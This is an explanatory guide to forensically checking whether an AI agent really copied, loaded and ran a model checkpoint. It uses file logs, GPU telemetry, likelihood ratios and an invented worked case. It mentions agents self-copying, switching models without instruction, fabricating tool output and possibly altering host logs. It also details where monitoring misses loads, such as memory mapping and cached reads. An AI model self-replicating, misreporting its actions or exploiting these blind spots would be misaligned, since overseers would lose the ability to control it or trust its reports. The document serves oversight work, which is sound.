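Beresford (2013) reported that the manual page for Linux's mount command left out relatime's 24-hour rule. A reader of that page would conclude that an unmodified file keeps the time of its first read indefinitely. According to manual text in a Red Hat bug report, "noatime" stops access-time updates, while "strictatime" turns on an update at every access. The investigator should look up the setting in the kernel's own list of mounted file systems, because the configuration file may not show it. Red Hat's *Why are filesystems mounted with the relatime option?* gives an example in which the configuration file contains only "defaults" while the kernel's list shows relatime.

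Access times may reveal a load that disk counters miss, because Linux can update access times even when a program gets the data from host memory and causes no disk traffic. Reading the original disk could overwrite these times, so the investigator should work on a read-only image.

### Opening, reading and mapping a checkpoint

When the Linux audit system logs that a program opened a checkpoint, the entry includes the process ID, the program's name and the file's inode number. The system normally doesn't log reads, because a busy program makes so many that the log would become too large. Another Linux interface, fanotify, can report opens and reads as separate events, but a read event doesn't include how many bytes were read.

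A program may open a checkpoint and read almost none of it. Safetensors, a common checkpoint format, begins each file with a short header that lists the name, number format, shape and position of every tensor. A tool can read a few kilobytes of header to find out how large the model is, and close the file. The audit log would contain the same kind of entry as for a full load.

Which files a program opened can help to distinguish loading a model from other reads of its files. Publishers usually split large checkpoints into many files, and a loader has to open all of them. If a program opened only one of 30 files, it did not load the whole model from that copy.

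Programs can also read a file without ordinary read calls by using memory mapping, in which the kernel makes the file available as part of the program's own memory. The kernel at first sets up only the addresses. When the program uses an address whose data are not yet in host memory, the processor interrupts the program while the kernel loads that part of the file from disk. Safetensors permits this because it stores each tensor as an unbroken run of bytes that a program can use in place. A tool that traces read calls would record the open, the mapping and perhaps a read of the header, but nothing more while the program read 16 gigabytes of weights. Fanotify does not report reads through a mapping either.

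For each running process, Linux counts the bytes returned by its read calls and the bytes it caused the kernel to fetch from storage. Both counts disappear when the process exits. The table shows roughly how much a 16-gigabyte load would add to each count.

| How the program loads the checkpoint | Bytes returned by read calls | Bytes fetched from disk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reads, file not in host memory | 16 GB | 16 GB |
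| Ordinary reads, file already in host memory | 16 GB | Almost none |
| Memory mapping, file not in host memory | Almost none | 16 GB |
| Memory mapping, file already in host memory | Almost none | Almost none |
| Direct transfer from disk to GPU | Usually almost none | 16 GB |

The first two rows differ because of the page cache, the part of host memory where Linux keeps recently used file data. Cached data is especially likely after a self-copy, because copying a file on the same machine usually leaves the new copy in the cache. If the machine has enough free memory and the agent starts the server a few minutes later, the disk counters may show the copying but no read when the server loads the model.

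NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage moves data from a drive to GPU memory without passing it through host memory. This transfer doesn't fill the page cache, so a second load has to read the disk again. A process still has to open the file, and the data still reaches GPU memory.

### Checkpoints on other machines

If the checkpoint is on a network file system, the local disk counters may stay flat throughout the load because the data arrive over the network. The investigator should look for about 16 gigabytes of incoming network traffic and ask for the file server's log. That log may show the client machine and the file, but usually not the process. It also won't include reads served from the client's cache.

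Cloud providers often keep checkpoints in object stores. If the owner has turned on access logging, the log typically records each request's object name, account, time and bytes sent. A loader may fetch one large object in hundreds of parts, so the investigator has to add them up, allowing for retries. A request for the object's metadata returns its size without any weights, much as reading a safetensors header does. These logs are valuable because they are kept outside the suspect machine, but a download to disk and a load straight into a GPU can leave identical entries.

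### Other programs that read every byte

A full read of the checkpoint rules out a quick look at its header, but copying, hashing and backup read the whole file just as loading the model does. Other traces can distinguish these operations. A copy normally writes as many bytes as it reads, to a disk or the network. A checksum program writes almost nothing and never sends the data to a GPU. A backup program usually reads neighbouring files too, many of them unrelated to the model.

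On file systems such as XFS and Btrfs, a tool can copy a file without reading its data by creating a second file that shares the first one's disk blocks. A 16-gigabyte checkpoint then appears in a new location almost instantly, so the missing disk traffic does not mean that the agent falsely reported the copy.

Loading a model once can read more bytes than its checkpoint contains. If a server starts a separate process for each of four GPUs, every process may read the whole file and keep only its own quarter. The read total would be 64 gigabytes for a 16-gigabyte model, while the GPUs together would receive about 16. Bytes sent to the GPUs are therefore a better measure of the model's size than bytes read from the file.

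### The size of the weights

If a model has *N* weights of *b* bits each, divided evenly among *G* GPUs, each GPU needs

*N* × *b* / (8 × *G*)

bytes to hold them. The table gives the results in gigabytes.

| Number of weights | 16 bits, one GPU | 8 bits, one GPU | 4 bits, one GPU | 16 bits, each of four GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
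| 70 billion | 140 | 70 | 35 | 35 |

A rise of 16 gigabytes on one GPU would fit an 8-billion-weight model at 16 bits or a 32-billion-weight model at 4 bits. It would also fit a quarter of the larger model at 16 bits, so the investigator should check the machine's other GPUs before settling on a size. Dozens of published models have about 8 billion weights, so a matching size can't by itself confirm a claim about which model was loaded, though a mismatch can rule one out.

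How the weights are spread across GPUs gives some further information. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest form of data parallelism, in which each worker keeps a replica of the model. Every GPU would then show the full 16 gigabytes. If the software places consecutive layers on different GPUs, each GPU shows only part of that total, and the parts may be unequal.

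Real sizes differ a little from the formula. Four-bit formats also store scaling factors and often leave some layers at 16 bits, so a "4-bit" model of 8 billion weights takes up noticeably more than 4 gigabytes. Many GPU tools also report memory in mebibytes (1,048,576 bytes), so 16 gigabytes appears as about 15,260. Someone who read that as 15.26 gigabytes would think almost a twentieth of the model was missing.

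### Reserved memory

The final level of GPU memory often says little about the model. vLLM has a setting, gpu-memory-utilization, for the share of the GPU's memory that the server may use. *LLM-Guided Runtime Parameter Optimization for Energy-Efficient Model Inference* (2026) describes a test in which researchers set it to 0.55 on a GPU with 16 gigabytes, which allows about

0.55 × 16 = 8.8 gigabytes

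At 16 bits, the weights of a 1-billion-parameter model would take 2 gigabytes, and those of a 3-billion-parameter model would take 6. In either case, vLLM would give most of the remaining memory to the KV cache, and memory use would settle near 8.8 gigabytes. The investigator can infer vLLM's memory setting from that level. The weights can't be larger than that level either, unless the server kept some of them in host memory.

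The size of the weights is visible earlier, when memory use plateaus after loading ends and before vLLM reserves the cache. In the start-ups that Kabakibo and colleagues timed, vLLM spent 11 to 21 seconds of that period compiling code. A collector that takes a reading every ten seconds should record at least one value on the plateau, and one that takes a reading every 30 seconds has a roughly 37 to 70 percent chance of doing so. The reading will be somewhat higher than the size of the weights because the GPU software needs memory too. If the server reuses compiled code from an earlier start, the plateau is shorter and easier to miss.

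The size of the cache offers another check. For each token, the KV cache stores two sets of numbers per layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers, so at two bytes per number one token takes

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes

The cache would hold about 397,000 tokens if it had 52 gigabytes of GPU memory. vLLM normally prints the cache's capacity in tokens when it starts. If a tool result showed 4 million tokens for this model, with the same memory and number format, that would suggest that the architecture was different or the line was made up.

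A program can also hold GPU memory that it isn't using. PyTorch, the framework beneath vLLM and many other AI programs, keeps memory after a program releases it so that it can be reused without another request to the GPU driver. JAX, another framework, reserves three-quarters of the GPU's memory by default when it starts. Omnia defines memory in use as memory "currently allocated by processes", which includes this idle memory.

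An agent that says it deleted a model may be telling the truth even if memory use doesn't fall. Likewise, a program that already holds 60 gigabytes of GPU memory can load a new 16-gigabyte model without any rise in reported memory. A total of bytes transferred over PCIe would still include that load, so a flat memory chart doesn't rule it out.

The contents of GPU memory would be much better evidence of which model was loaded than the amount of memory in use. *GPUBreach* (2026), a study of attacks on GPUs, compared weights taken from GPU memory with statistical profiles of four model families, each with about 7 billion weights. It identified the family reliably, but Llama 2 and two of its variants had the same scores to two decimal places. An original Mistral model scored 0.94 against the Llama 2 profile, close to the Llama 2 models' own score of 0.99. An investigator with lawful access to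 a running server and to the reference checkpoint could instead search the memory for exact runs of weights from the checkpoint. That should separate the original from most fine-tuned versions, though servers often rearrange or convert weights when they load them, which could prevent an exact match.

### Prompt processing and token generation

Once the model is in memory, it answers a request in two phases that use the GPU differently. During the first, prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. Wang and colleagues describe this as a short period of intense calculation, with high power and high Tensor Core activity. During the second, decode, the model produces one token at a time and rereads its weights from GPU memory for each one. Decode lasts longer, and power and Tensor Core activity are lower because the GPU spends much of its time waiting for data.

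A rough calculation shows how unequal the phases are. Processing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per weight. A prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore requires about 16 trillion operations from a model with 8 billion weights, which an H100 could in theory finish in 16 milliseconds. To write a reply of 1,000 tokens, the same GPU has to read 16 gigabytes of weights 1,000 times. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes a second, so the reply takes at least

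1,000 × 16 / 3,350 = 4.8 seconds

This minimum can be used to test a claim. Suppose a transcript describes an 8-billion-weight model at 16 bits running on one H100 and returning 1,000 tokens in two seconds. Part of that description is probably false. The model may have been smaller, the weights may have had 4 bits each, or the reply may have come from elsewhere. Some servers do beat the minimum by having a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check together, so the investigator should find out whether that feature was on.

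Generation speed can also distinguish two models that fill the same amount of memory. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, takes up about 60 gigabytes at 16 bits but uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token. It can therefore generate text several times faster than a model of the same size that uses all its weights for every token.

The same model doesn't always produce the same activity, however. Servers often save the results for the start of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) reports that one measure of processor utilisation was about 97 percent for a prefill calculation without saved results and about 9 percent for the corresponding calculation with them. If an agent sends its copy of the model a series of prompts with the same opening instructions, the first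 may cause a strong burst of activity and the rest much weaker ones.

*From Servers to Sites* (2026) reports that power readings during inference fall into a few levels, which it fits separately for each combination of hardware, model and configuration. The levels were usually distinct for ordinary models but tended to overlap for mixture-of-experts models. These levels could help an investigator who can rerun the alleged model on the same hardware, but levels from a different configuration would be a poor guide.

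### How well telemetry identifies a workload

Researchers have tried for years to work out from telemetry what a GPU is running. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents telemetry from 3,430 labelled jobs on a university cluster. The jobs trained 26 kinds of neural network, mostly for image recognition, with a few small language models. In each test, a classifier received one minute of readings from seven sensors, including utilisation, memory, temperature and power, sampled about nine times a second.

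The best of their standard classifiers identified the right network 93 percent of the time from a minute in the middle of a job. The same method was right 82 percent of the time from the first minute. Tang and colleagues suggest that data loading may look alike whatever the network, which would make the model harder to identify for an investigator who has telemetry only from the load. The figures may also be somewhat high. Many jobs used several GPUs, and if series from one job were in both the training set and the test set, the test would have been easier. A classifier trained on 26 networks will also assign one of those 26 names to any series, even one from a model that was not in its training set.

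Loading evidently does leave traces that differ between models, but ordinary telemetry is far too coarse to capture them the way *PAGE404* (2026), another study of attacks on GPUs, did. Its classifier identified language models from the burst of activity at load time with 72 percent accuracy, even on a different cloud provider from the one that supplied its training data. The measurements came from a program that shared the victim's platform and took about 2,500 samples a second.

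*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes the most relevant recent result, a classifier that distinguishes training from other GPU work. Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 jobs on nine GPU models and recorded nine standard measurements once a second. The jobs included language-model inference, training, cryptocurrency mining, scientific computing and video processing. The classifier was correct in 98.2 percent of cases, and almost as accurate with only five seconds of data. It wrongly labelled other work as training 3.06 percent of the time.

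When Rahman and Tajdari left one GPU model out of the training data, the classifier's accuracy on that model was at least 99.4 percent for ordinary workloads. It was between 43 and 87 percent for the hardest kinds of disguised training that were new to the classifier.

In a suspected self-copy, the classifier can make fine-tuning an unlikely explanation for the file read and memory rise. It can't confirm that the GPU was running inference, because it also classes mining and an idle GPU as "not training". The classifier also needs genuine readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) identifies the operator's control over the software that reads the counters as the main weakness of such methods, and instead uses a current probe clipped to the GPU's power supply.

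*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a claim about a particular model. It uses detailed performance counters to check whether a model is at least, or at most, as large as its operator claims. The *Wave* repository from sept-usc includes tests on GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models with claimed sizes 25 percent above and below the true one. Rahman and Tajdari say that Wave identifies types of inference with 87 to 93 percent accuracy, but that collecting the counters increases running time by 1,200 to 5,300 percent. A 3-second reply would take between 39 seconds and nearly three minutes. No operator would collect these counters all day, so Wave is suited to a server that is still running when the investigator arrives.

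Investigators who have only ordinary power readings could compare them with a prediction. *WattGPU* (Fadel Argerich, Fürst and Patiño-Martínez, 2026) predicts language models' average power and time between tokens on GPUs that were not used to develop it. The tests covered 42 models with up to 27 billion weights. For servers answering requests, the median error was at most 13.5 percent for power and 8.5 percent for the time between tokens. If the method predicted 300 watts, an actual reading of 260 or 340 would be unremarkable.

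Such a margin would rarely separate two models of similar size, and power is even less informative under heavy load. Wang and colleagues found that larger models, longer prompts and more simultaneous requests raise power only until the GPU reaches its limit, after which extra work slows replies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows more generally that different workloads can produce exactly the same power trace.

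### Rival explanations

The table lists common alternatives to a self-copy and the observation that best separates each of them from the claim.

| Rival explanation | What it can imitate | What separates it from the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Another user's job | Memory rise and GPU activity | The process holding the memory has no link to the agent, and the activity continues when the agent sends no prompts |
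| A different model of similar size | Bytes read, memory rise and activity | The server opened a different file, or recomputed replies don't match the named weights |
| Fine-tuning the same checkpoint | File read, transfer to the GPU and memory rise | The program reads training data, saves new weights and shows a repeating power pattern |
| Cryptocurrency mining | Long periods of high activity and power | No transfer the size of the checkpoint, and usually little Tensor Core activity |
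| A GPU memory test | A sudden rise to nearly full memory | No checkpoint read, and little data arriving over PCIe |

Mining and memory tests are fairly easy to rule out if the records include transfers, because neither needs to copy a checkpoint to the GPU. A memory test usually generates its test patterns on the GPU and releases the memory when it finishes.

Fine-tuning is harder to exclude because it also starts by opening the same checkpoint and loading the same weights. Wang and colleagues, whose dataset contains 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs, found two steady power levels at start-up in both. The differences appear later. A fine-tuning program repeatedly runs examples through the model, works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight should change, and updates the weights. When it saves a checkpoint, computation largely stops and the GPU's power falls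 almost to its idle level. A server handling a steady stream of requests doesn't show these regular drops.

Memory use can also help distinguish full fine-tuning from inference. Full fine-tuning with a common method takes about 16 bytes per weight for the weights and the extra numbers needed to update them, or about 128 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights. Inference with the same model needs about 16 gigabytes plus the cache. This doesn't work for LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. A LoRA run may use about as much memory as an inference server and save files of only a few hundred megabytes, so the investigator would have to rely on the run's use of training data and pattern of activity.

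A repeating power pattern alone should not count as proof of fine-tuning. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models inference as work without a characteristic frequency, because the group of requests the GPU handles together changes at every step. The researchers chose the strengths of the patterns in that model rather than measuring them. In Wang and colleagues' measurements, power did repeat when a fixed number of requests was always in progress, because the requests started and finished at about the same times. An agent that sends its copy a new prompt as soon as it receives each reply creates this kind of load. Its inference could look regular enough for an investigator to mistake it for training.

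Other kinds of work have less regular patterns. *Minos* (2026), a method of grouping GPU programs by their power use, compared Llama 3.1 inference with LSMS, a scientific program, on an AMD GPU. Llama's power use spiked throughout each run, while LSMS was close to idle most of the time, with occasional large bursts. Such a comparison can make a scientific job an unlikely explanation, but another language model could easily have produced spikes like Llama's.

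The hardest alternative to rule out is a different model of the same size, because its telemetry would look nearly the same. The file-access record is more useful here, provided the investigator computes a checksum of the file the server opened. A folder name or the model name in a server's settings is much weaker evidence, because anyone can choose those names.

The agent may also change models partway through its work, so the model named at the start of a transcript may not be the one that produced the replies at the end. Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reported in September that Irregular, an AI security lab, had observed agents doing this. This is a news report, so it should not count as independent confirmation of how the lab established the switch.

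If the agent stops one local server and starts another, GPU memory use should fall and rise again, and the second server should open a different checkpoint. If one program replaces the weights in memory it already holds, memory use may stay flat, and only a new file open and PCIe transfer would reveal the change. If the agent switches to a model hosted by another company, the local GPU may show no activity, and the investigator would need that company's log of which model answered.

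## A worked reconstruction and the strength of a match

After listing the rival explanations, an investigator still has to decide how strongly the records together support the agent's account. The following case is invented, including all its times and measurements.

An agent says it copied a model with 27 billion weights, loaded the copy and ran it. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 54 gigabytes, and the GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory. The transcript, whose timestamps are correct, shows a tool call starting a model server at 14:02:00 and the server's first reply at 14:05:30. The log of a separate storage server, whose timestamps are also correct, shows that a program began reading the copied checkpoint at 14:02:18 at 2 gigabytes a second. The log doesn't show when the read ended, but 54 gigabytes would take 27 seconds at that speed, so it should have ended at 14:02:45. The log also doesn't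 show which machine made the request, because the whole cluster reaches the storage server through one shared address.

The GPU telemetry comes from a host whose clock is 40 seconds ahead, give or take 5, according to messages it exchanged with other machines that day. Memory readings are 30 seconds apart, and there are none from 14:05 to 14:09.

### Correcting the clock

Without a correction, the telemetry seems to refute the claim. The host recorded only 0.5 gigabytes in use at 14:02:50, five seconds after the program should have finished reading. If the weights reach the GPU as the program reads them, about 54 gigabytes should have been in use by then.

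Subtracting 40 seconds from the host's times changes how they align with the other records. The last column shows the memory use expected if the claim is true, allowing for clock uncertainty.

| Host time | Correct time (± 5 s) | Memory in use | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:50 | 14:02:10 | 0.5 GB | 0.5 GB |
| 14:03:20 | 14:02:40 | 38 GB | 34.5 to 54.5 GB |
| 14:03:50 | 14:03:10 | 54.5 GB | At least 54.5 GB |
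| 14:04:20 | 14:03:40 | 72 GB | At least 54.5 GB |

The telemetry reading that seemed to refute the claim came before the file read began, even if the offset was only 35 seconds. The final reading of 72 gigabytes was consistent with a server allowed to reserve 90 percent of the GPU's memory.

The 38-gigabyte measurement allows a closer check. It is 37.5 gigabytes above the starting level, and reading that much data takes 18.75 seconds. The GPU should have reached 38 gigabytes at about 14:02:37, but the host's clock said 14:03:20, so the clock was about 43 seconds ahead. This supports the match because the estimate falls within the separately measured range of 35 to 45 seconds and could easily have fallen outside it. Correcting the clock by 43 seconds makes the timelines fit more closely, but that isn't further support, because the 43-second figure comes from the same measurement.

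The reconstruction assumes that data reach the GPU as the program reads them. If the host's clock had been right and the server had held the weights in host memory for about 43 seconds before passing them on, the telemetry could have looked the same. Only a separate measurement of the clock can distinguish a slow load from a fast clock. For the same reason, the uncorrected times would have disproved only the combination of the claim and an assumption about how the server loads its weights, not the claim alone.

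### Energy used during the gap

The first reply came at about 14:06:10 on the host's clock, when there was no telemetry. The collector did save the energy counter at 14:05:00 and 14:09:00, and it rose by 48,000 joules between them. A GPU that draws 90 watts when idle would have used

240 × 90 = 21,600 joules

which leaves 26,400. If the GPU draws 400 watts when active, or 310 more than when idle, the excess is enough for

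26,400 / 310 ≈ 85 seconds

of work. An idle figure of 120 watts would give about 69 seconds instead.

The counter doesn't show when the GPU did this work or what kind of work it was. The length of the reply is a partial check. If the GPU is an H100, it can read 54 gigabytes of weights about 62 times a second, so a reply of 500 tokens would take at least 8 seconds. The energy is easily enough for that, but up to 77 seconds of work remain unexplained. The investigator should look in the transcript for other prompts during those four minutes. If there are none, something else probably caused most of the work, and might have caused all of it.

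### How often a match happens by chance

Suppose that programs unconnected with the agent load a model of about this size onto this GPU six times a day, at random times. Before opening the telemetry, the investigator decided to count any load that began within 120 seconds of the tool call. The probability that an unrelated load falls in that window is about

6 × 120 / 86,400 = 0.0083

or 0.8 percent. This is correct if the transcript named the GPU. If it didn't, and the investigator searched all 100 GPUs in the cluster, the probability of finding at least one unrelated load is

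1 − (1 − 0.0083)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.57

or 57 percent. The search would probably have found a match even if the agent had loaded nothing.

The length of the window matters too, which is a good reason to measure clock offsets carefully.

| Window | One GPU, named in advance | At least one of 100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.14% | 13% |
| 120 seconds | 0.8% | 57% |
| 300 seconds | 2.1% | 88% |

*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) deals with the same problem in detecting reused data in scientific figures. Two unrelated data series might agree at a single point about once in a million comparisons, which is "small but not rare once a whole corpus is scanned". Its method therefore relies on long runs of matching points and leaves out values too common to be informative. In the invented case, the investigator should leave out the 72-gigabyte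 reading, because any server with the same memory limit would produce it.

Loads don't happen at random times. If all six took place during an eight-hour working day, the chance of an unrelated load in a 120-second window during those hours would be 2.5 percent for one GPU and 92 percent for 100. Galbraith, Smyth and Stern (2020), in *Quantifying the association between discrete event time series*, studied events that cluster in time. For a single pair of event series with no wider population for comparison, they estimated the probability of a coincidental match by resampling, and they tested the approach on logs of computer activity. An investigator could do a similar but simpler check by placing the 120-second window at many comparable times on other days and counting how often a load falls inside it.

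A related method applies if the agent started its server several times. *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series* (2015) tests whether floods trigger epidemics by counting how often one kind of event follows another within a set window, with an optional delay. For a model server, the delay would be the startup time before it reads the checkpoint.

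### The likelihood ratio

A chance rate covers only the case in which the claim is false. The likelihood ratio compares it with the case in which the claim is true. Fenton and Neil (2021), in *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence*, define it as

*P*(evidence if the claim is true) / *P*(evidence if the claim is false)

If a real load would almost certainly begin within the window, the ratio for a GPU named in advance is 1 / 0.0083, or about 120. If the investigator searched 100 GPUs and can say only that at least one matched, the ratio is 1 / 0.57, or about 1.8.

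The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, offers standard wording for such ratios. An expert can say that the observations are "much more probable" under one account than the other if the ratio is in the hundreds, but should say that they don't help to decide between the two if it is between 1 and 3. The same telemetry can therefore be fairly strong evidence or almost none, depending on whether the transcript named the GPU. The guidance also recommends giving only an order of magnitude when the data are limited, so an investigator with a rough count of daily loads should not report "120".

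A better way of calculating the ratio doesn't eliminate chance matches. *Forensic Identification* (2012), a mathematical study of searches in DNA databases, proves that a ratio of *x* is *x* times as common among true sources as among unrelated people. So at most one unrelated candidate in *x* should reach a ratio of *x* or more. In a search of 100 unrelated GPUs, it would be unsurprising if one reached a ratio of 100.

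To get the odds that the claim is true, the investigator has to multiply the odds before the evidence by the ratio, as with a search that finds nothing, because the ratio is not itself the probability of the claim.

Fenton and Neil give the example of a crime on an island where a suspect called Fred lives with 1,000 other people. His DNA matches a partial profile from the scene that one person in 100 shares. About ten other islanders should match, so the chance that the DNA is his is only one in 11, though it may seem to be 99 percent. For the agent, suppose that half of all such reports are true. The odds before the evidence are then 1 to 1, and a likelihood ratio of 120 makes the claim more than 99 percent probable. If only one such report in 100 is true, the same evidence makes it about 55 percent probable.

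A more serious difficulty is deciding what "false" includes. Fenton and Neil point out that the ratio is a valid measure of the evidence only if the two hypotheses cover every possibility between them. The figure of 120 compares the claim with an unrelated load that happened to occur at the right time. It ignores the possibility that the harness loaded a test model as part of a health check, or that the agent loaded a different model of the same size. Either would match the tool call as reliably as a true account. If explanations like these make up even a tenth of the probability that the claim is false, the chance of a match when it is false becomes

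0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.0083 ≈ 0.107

and the ratio falls from 120 to about 9. Ruling out a health check may therefore do more for the case than measuring the clocks more accurately.

### Records that are not independent

Multiplying the ratios for separate records works only if the records are independent once one knows whether the claim is true. In another of Fenton and Neil's examples, DNA evidence has a ratio of 100 and an eyewitness identification has a ratio of 5, which multiply to 500. If the witness already knew the DNA result, the identification has a ratio of only 3, and the combined ratio is 300.

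The records in the invented case are much less independent than that. Suppose that other programs also read this checkpoint six times a day, and that half of those reads load it onto this GPU. Taken alone, a read within the window has a ratio of about 120, and so does a rise in GPU memory. Multiplying them gives 14,400. But if someone else's read did fall in the window, there was already a one in two chance that a memory rise would follow. The rise is then only twice as probable if the claim is true, and the combined ratio is

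120 × 2 = 240

Simple multiplication overstates the evidence by a factor of 60. The Forensic Science Regulator calls this "double-counting". Renooij (2016) notes in *Evidence Evaluation* that people often combine evidence in this naive way. The University of Dundee's *Parallel evidence schemes* advises experts to justify independence whenever they assume it, but adds that the scientific literature has little data to help them do so.

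Records can also depend on one another in ways that aren't obvious from their contents. *Error, Uncertainty, and Loss in Digital Evidence* (Casey, 2002) describes a 1995 murder case in which the suspect said he had been at work. His alibi relied largely on the time when someone had last configured a network device there. The device had no clock of its own and took the time from a computer that the suspect controlled, which also held the only log of that time. The device's record was therefore no more trustworthy than the suspect's computer. Investigators had not seized the computer, so nobody could establish whether the time was genuine, and he was convicted.

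In the invented case, the memory readings and the energy counter come from the same GPU driver, through the same collector, with times from the same clock, so they should count as one source. The storage log is a separate source, and so is the transcript if the harness saved it on another machine.

Another problem is that, unless the model was already in memory, the energy reading does not support the claim that it ran. Fenton and Neil say that multiplying ratios fails when evidence bears on a claim through other uncertain facts. They recommend a Bayesian network, a diagram of how facts influence one another, with probabilities attached to each. For a single self-copy, most of those probabilities would be guesses, but drawing the diagram would still be worthwhile because the investigator would have to write down which records share a cause.

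### Removing one record at a time

We can also judge how much each record contributes by considering what would be left without it. The table covers the three parts of the agent's claim separately.

| Record removed | A program read the checkpoint | The weights were in GPU memory | The model replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Supported by the storage log | Supported by the match in time and size | Transcript only, though the energy reading allows it |
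| Storage log | Transcript only | Something of about the right size was | Transcript only, though the energy reading allows it |
| GPU telemetry | Supported, but perhaps not to the end of the file | Transcript only | Transcript only |
| Transcript | Supported, with no link to the agent | Supported, with no link to the agent | No evidence of a reply |

Without the storage log, the telemetry would still show that about 54 gigabytes reached the GPU, but only the transcript would identify the checkpoint. Without the telemetry, the read could have been the start of a backup. The investigator would also lose the best sign that the read finished, which is the telemetry's level of 54.5 gigabytes, because the log shows only the read's start time and speed.

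Without the transcript, the investigator could still match the storage log to the telemetry and conclude that someone probably loaded this model, but nothing would suggest that the agent did. The 85 seconds of work would then show little more than that the GPU was busy.

The reply is the weakest part of the claim because the transcript is the only record of it. Better clocks or a second storage log wouldn't help.

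### Adding a process link

Suppose the investigator now finds the host's process and file logs. They show that the harness started a shell for the tool call, that this shell launched the server, and that the server opened the checkpoint. The GPU driver's list shows the same process, with the same start time, holding 72 gigabytes of GPU memory.

This makes the agent's responsibility for the load much clearer. The read and the memory rise no longer need to match in time, so it doesn't matter how many other loads happened that day or how many GPUs the investigator searched. The link also rules out another user's job, and it rules out a health check if the harness started that shell only for the agent's command. If the file's checksum matches the named model's, a different model of the same size is no longer a likely explanation either.

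The ratio of 120 from the time match should not be multiplied by the ratio for this new evidence. A server that started after the tool call, read the file and filled the GPU would almost certainly have done so within the window, whichever model it was loading, so the time match now mainly serves to check that the logs are accurate.

The evidence for the reply is no stronger than before, because a server can load its weights and then fail to answer, as the servers in Palisade's replication tests often did. The process link also comes from the host's logs, so it is weak evidence if the agent had administrator rights when the host wrote them.

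### Adding a verified reply

Now suppose the harness saved the text of the first reply on another machine. The investigator recomputes the reply with a trusted copy of the weights, and the result matches the saved text except at a few near-ties. This is strong evidence that the named model produced the text. Running a model requires loading it, and loading it requires reading its weights, so the match supports all three parts of the claim to some extent.

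It doesn't show where any of this happened, because the agent could have forwarded the prompt to a hosted copy of the same weights. Casey warns of a similar problem with internet addresses. Several independent records may show the same source address for a connection, even though the person responsible was only passing traffic through it.

Together, the process link and the verified reply make forwarding a less plausible explanation, because the agent would have had to load 54 gigabytes onto a local GPU and then get its answer from somewhere else. It might do that if the local server crashed. A request ID in the server's log would help rule this out, as would a firewall log showing that the host made no outside connections between the prompt and the reply. The 85 seconds of GPU work is also more useful here, because a GPU that was idle between 14:05 and 14:09 could not have produced the reply.

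### A graded scale

Investigators have to summarise the evidence for people who won't read the logs. Casey proposed a scale with seven levels, from C0, for evidence that contradicts known facts, to C6, for tamper-proof evidence, which he thought did not yet exist. A single unprotected source is C2, or "somewhat uncertain". Several independent sources that agree but are not protected against tampering reach C4, or "probable". If they are protected, they reach C5, or "almost certain", even with small timing errors or some lost data.

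Such a scale requires a judgement about how easily someone could have altered each source. Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger (2024), in *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction*, list seven factors, including whether the user had permission to change the source and whether the machine had software that could edit it. They recommend treating a protected file as accessible if there are signs that the user gained higher privileges, which is the right approach for an agent that may have gained administrator rights.

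Casey intended his levels for data, not conclusions, because people can draw wrong conclusions from reliable data. Biedermann and Kotsoglou (2020), in *Digital evidence exceptionalism?*, criticise a later scale by Graeme Horsman for ignoring a similar distinction. They argue that its labels give the expert's opinion on whether a claim is true, when an expert at trial should report how strongly the evidence favours one claim over another. Casey has since endorsed that approach in *Communications of the ACM*. He cites a case between the World Anti-Doping Agency and its Russian counterpart, in which experts called the traces on a computer system "extremely more probable" if someone had used a secure-erase tool in January 2019.

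A scale for self-copies could combine these ideas by stating what the evidence favours and what it must include. The investigator would grade reading, loading and replying separately.

| Grade | What the investigator can report | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | The records would be very improbable if the claim were true | A working recorder on a corrected clock, which should have caught the event and did not |
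| Untested | The records are about as probable either way | Only the agent's word, a gap, or one match from a search of many machines |
| Compatible | The records are more probable if the claim is true than if an unrelated program produced them | Agreement in time and size after clock correction, with the chance rate stated |
| Linked | The records are much more probable if the agent's server loaded this checkpoint than if anything else did | Process links from the tool call to the file and the GPU memory, a checksum, and logs the agent could not have altered |
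| Verified | The reply is much more probable if the named weights produced it than if other weights did | A match with a recomputed reply, from text saved outside the suspect machine |
| Verified on this machine | The reply is much more probable if the agent's server produced it than if another machine did | The evidence for "linked" and "verified", plus an outside record that ties the reply to the server, or a live test with the network cut off |

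In the invented case, the load is compatible with the claim if the transcript named the GPU, and untested if the investigator found it by searching 100 GPUs. The process link raises the load's grade to "linked", but only if the agent could not have altered the host's logs. The reply is untested until the investigator recomputes it, then "verified". To reach the highest grade, the investigator would need the firewall log or a server that is still running.
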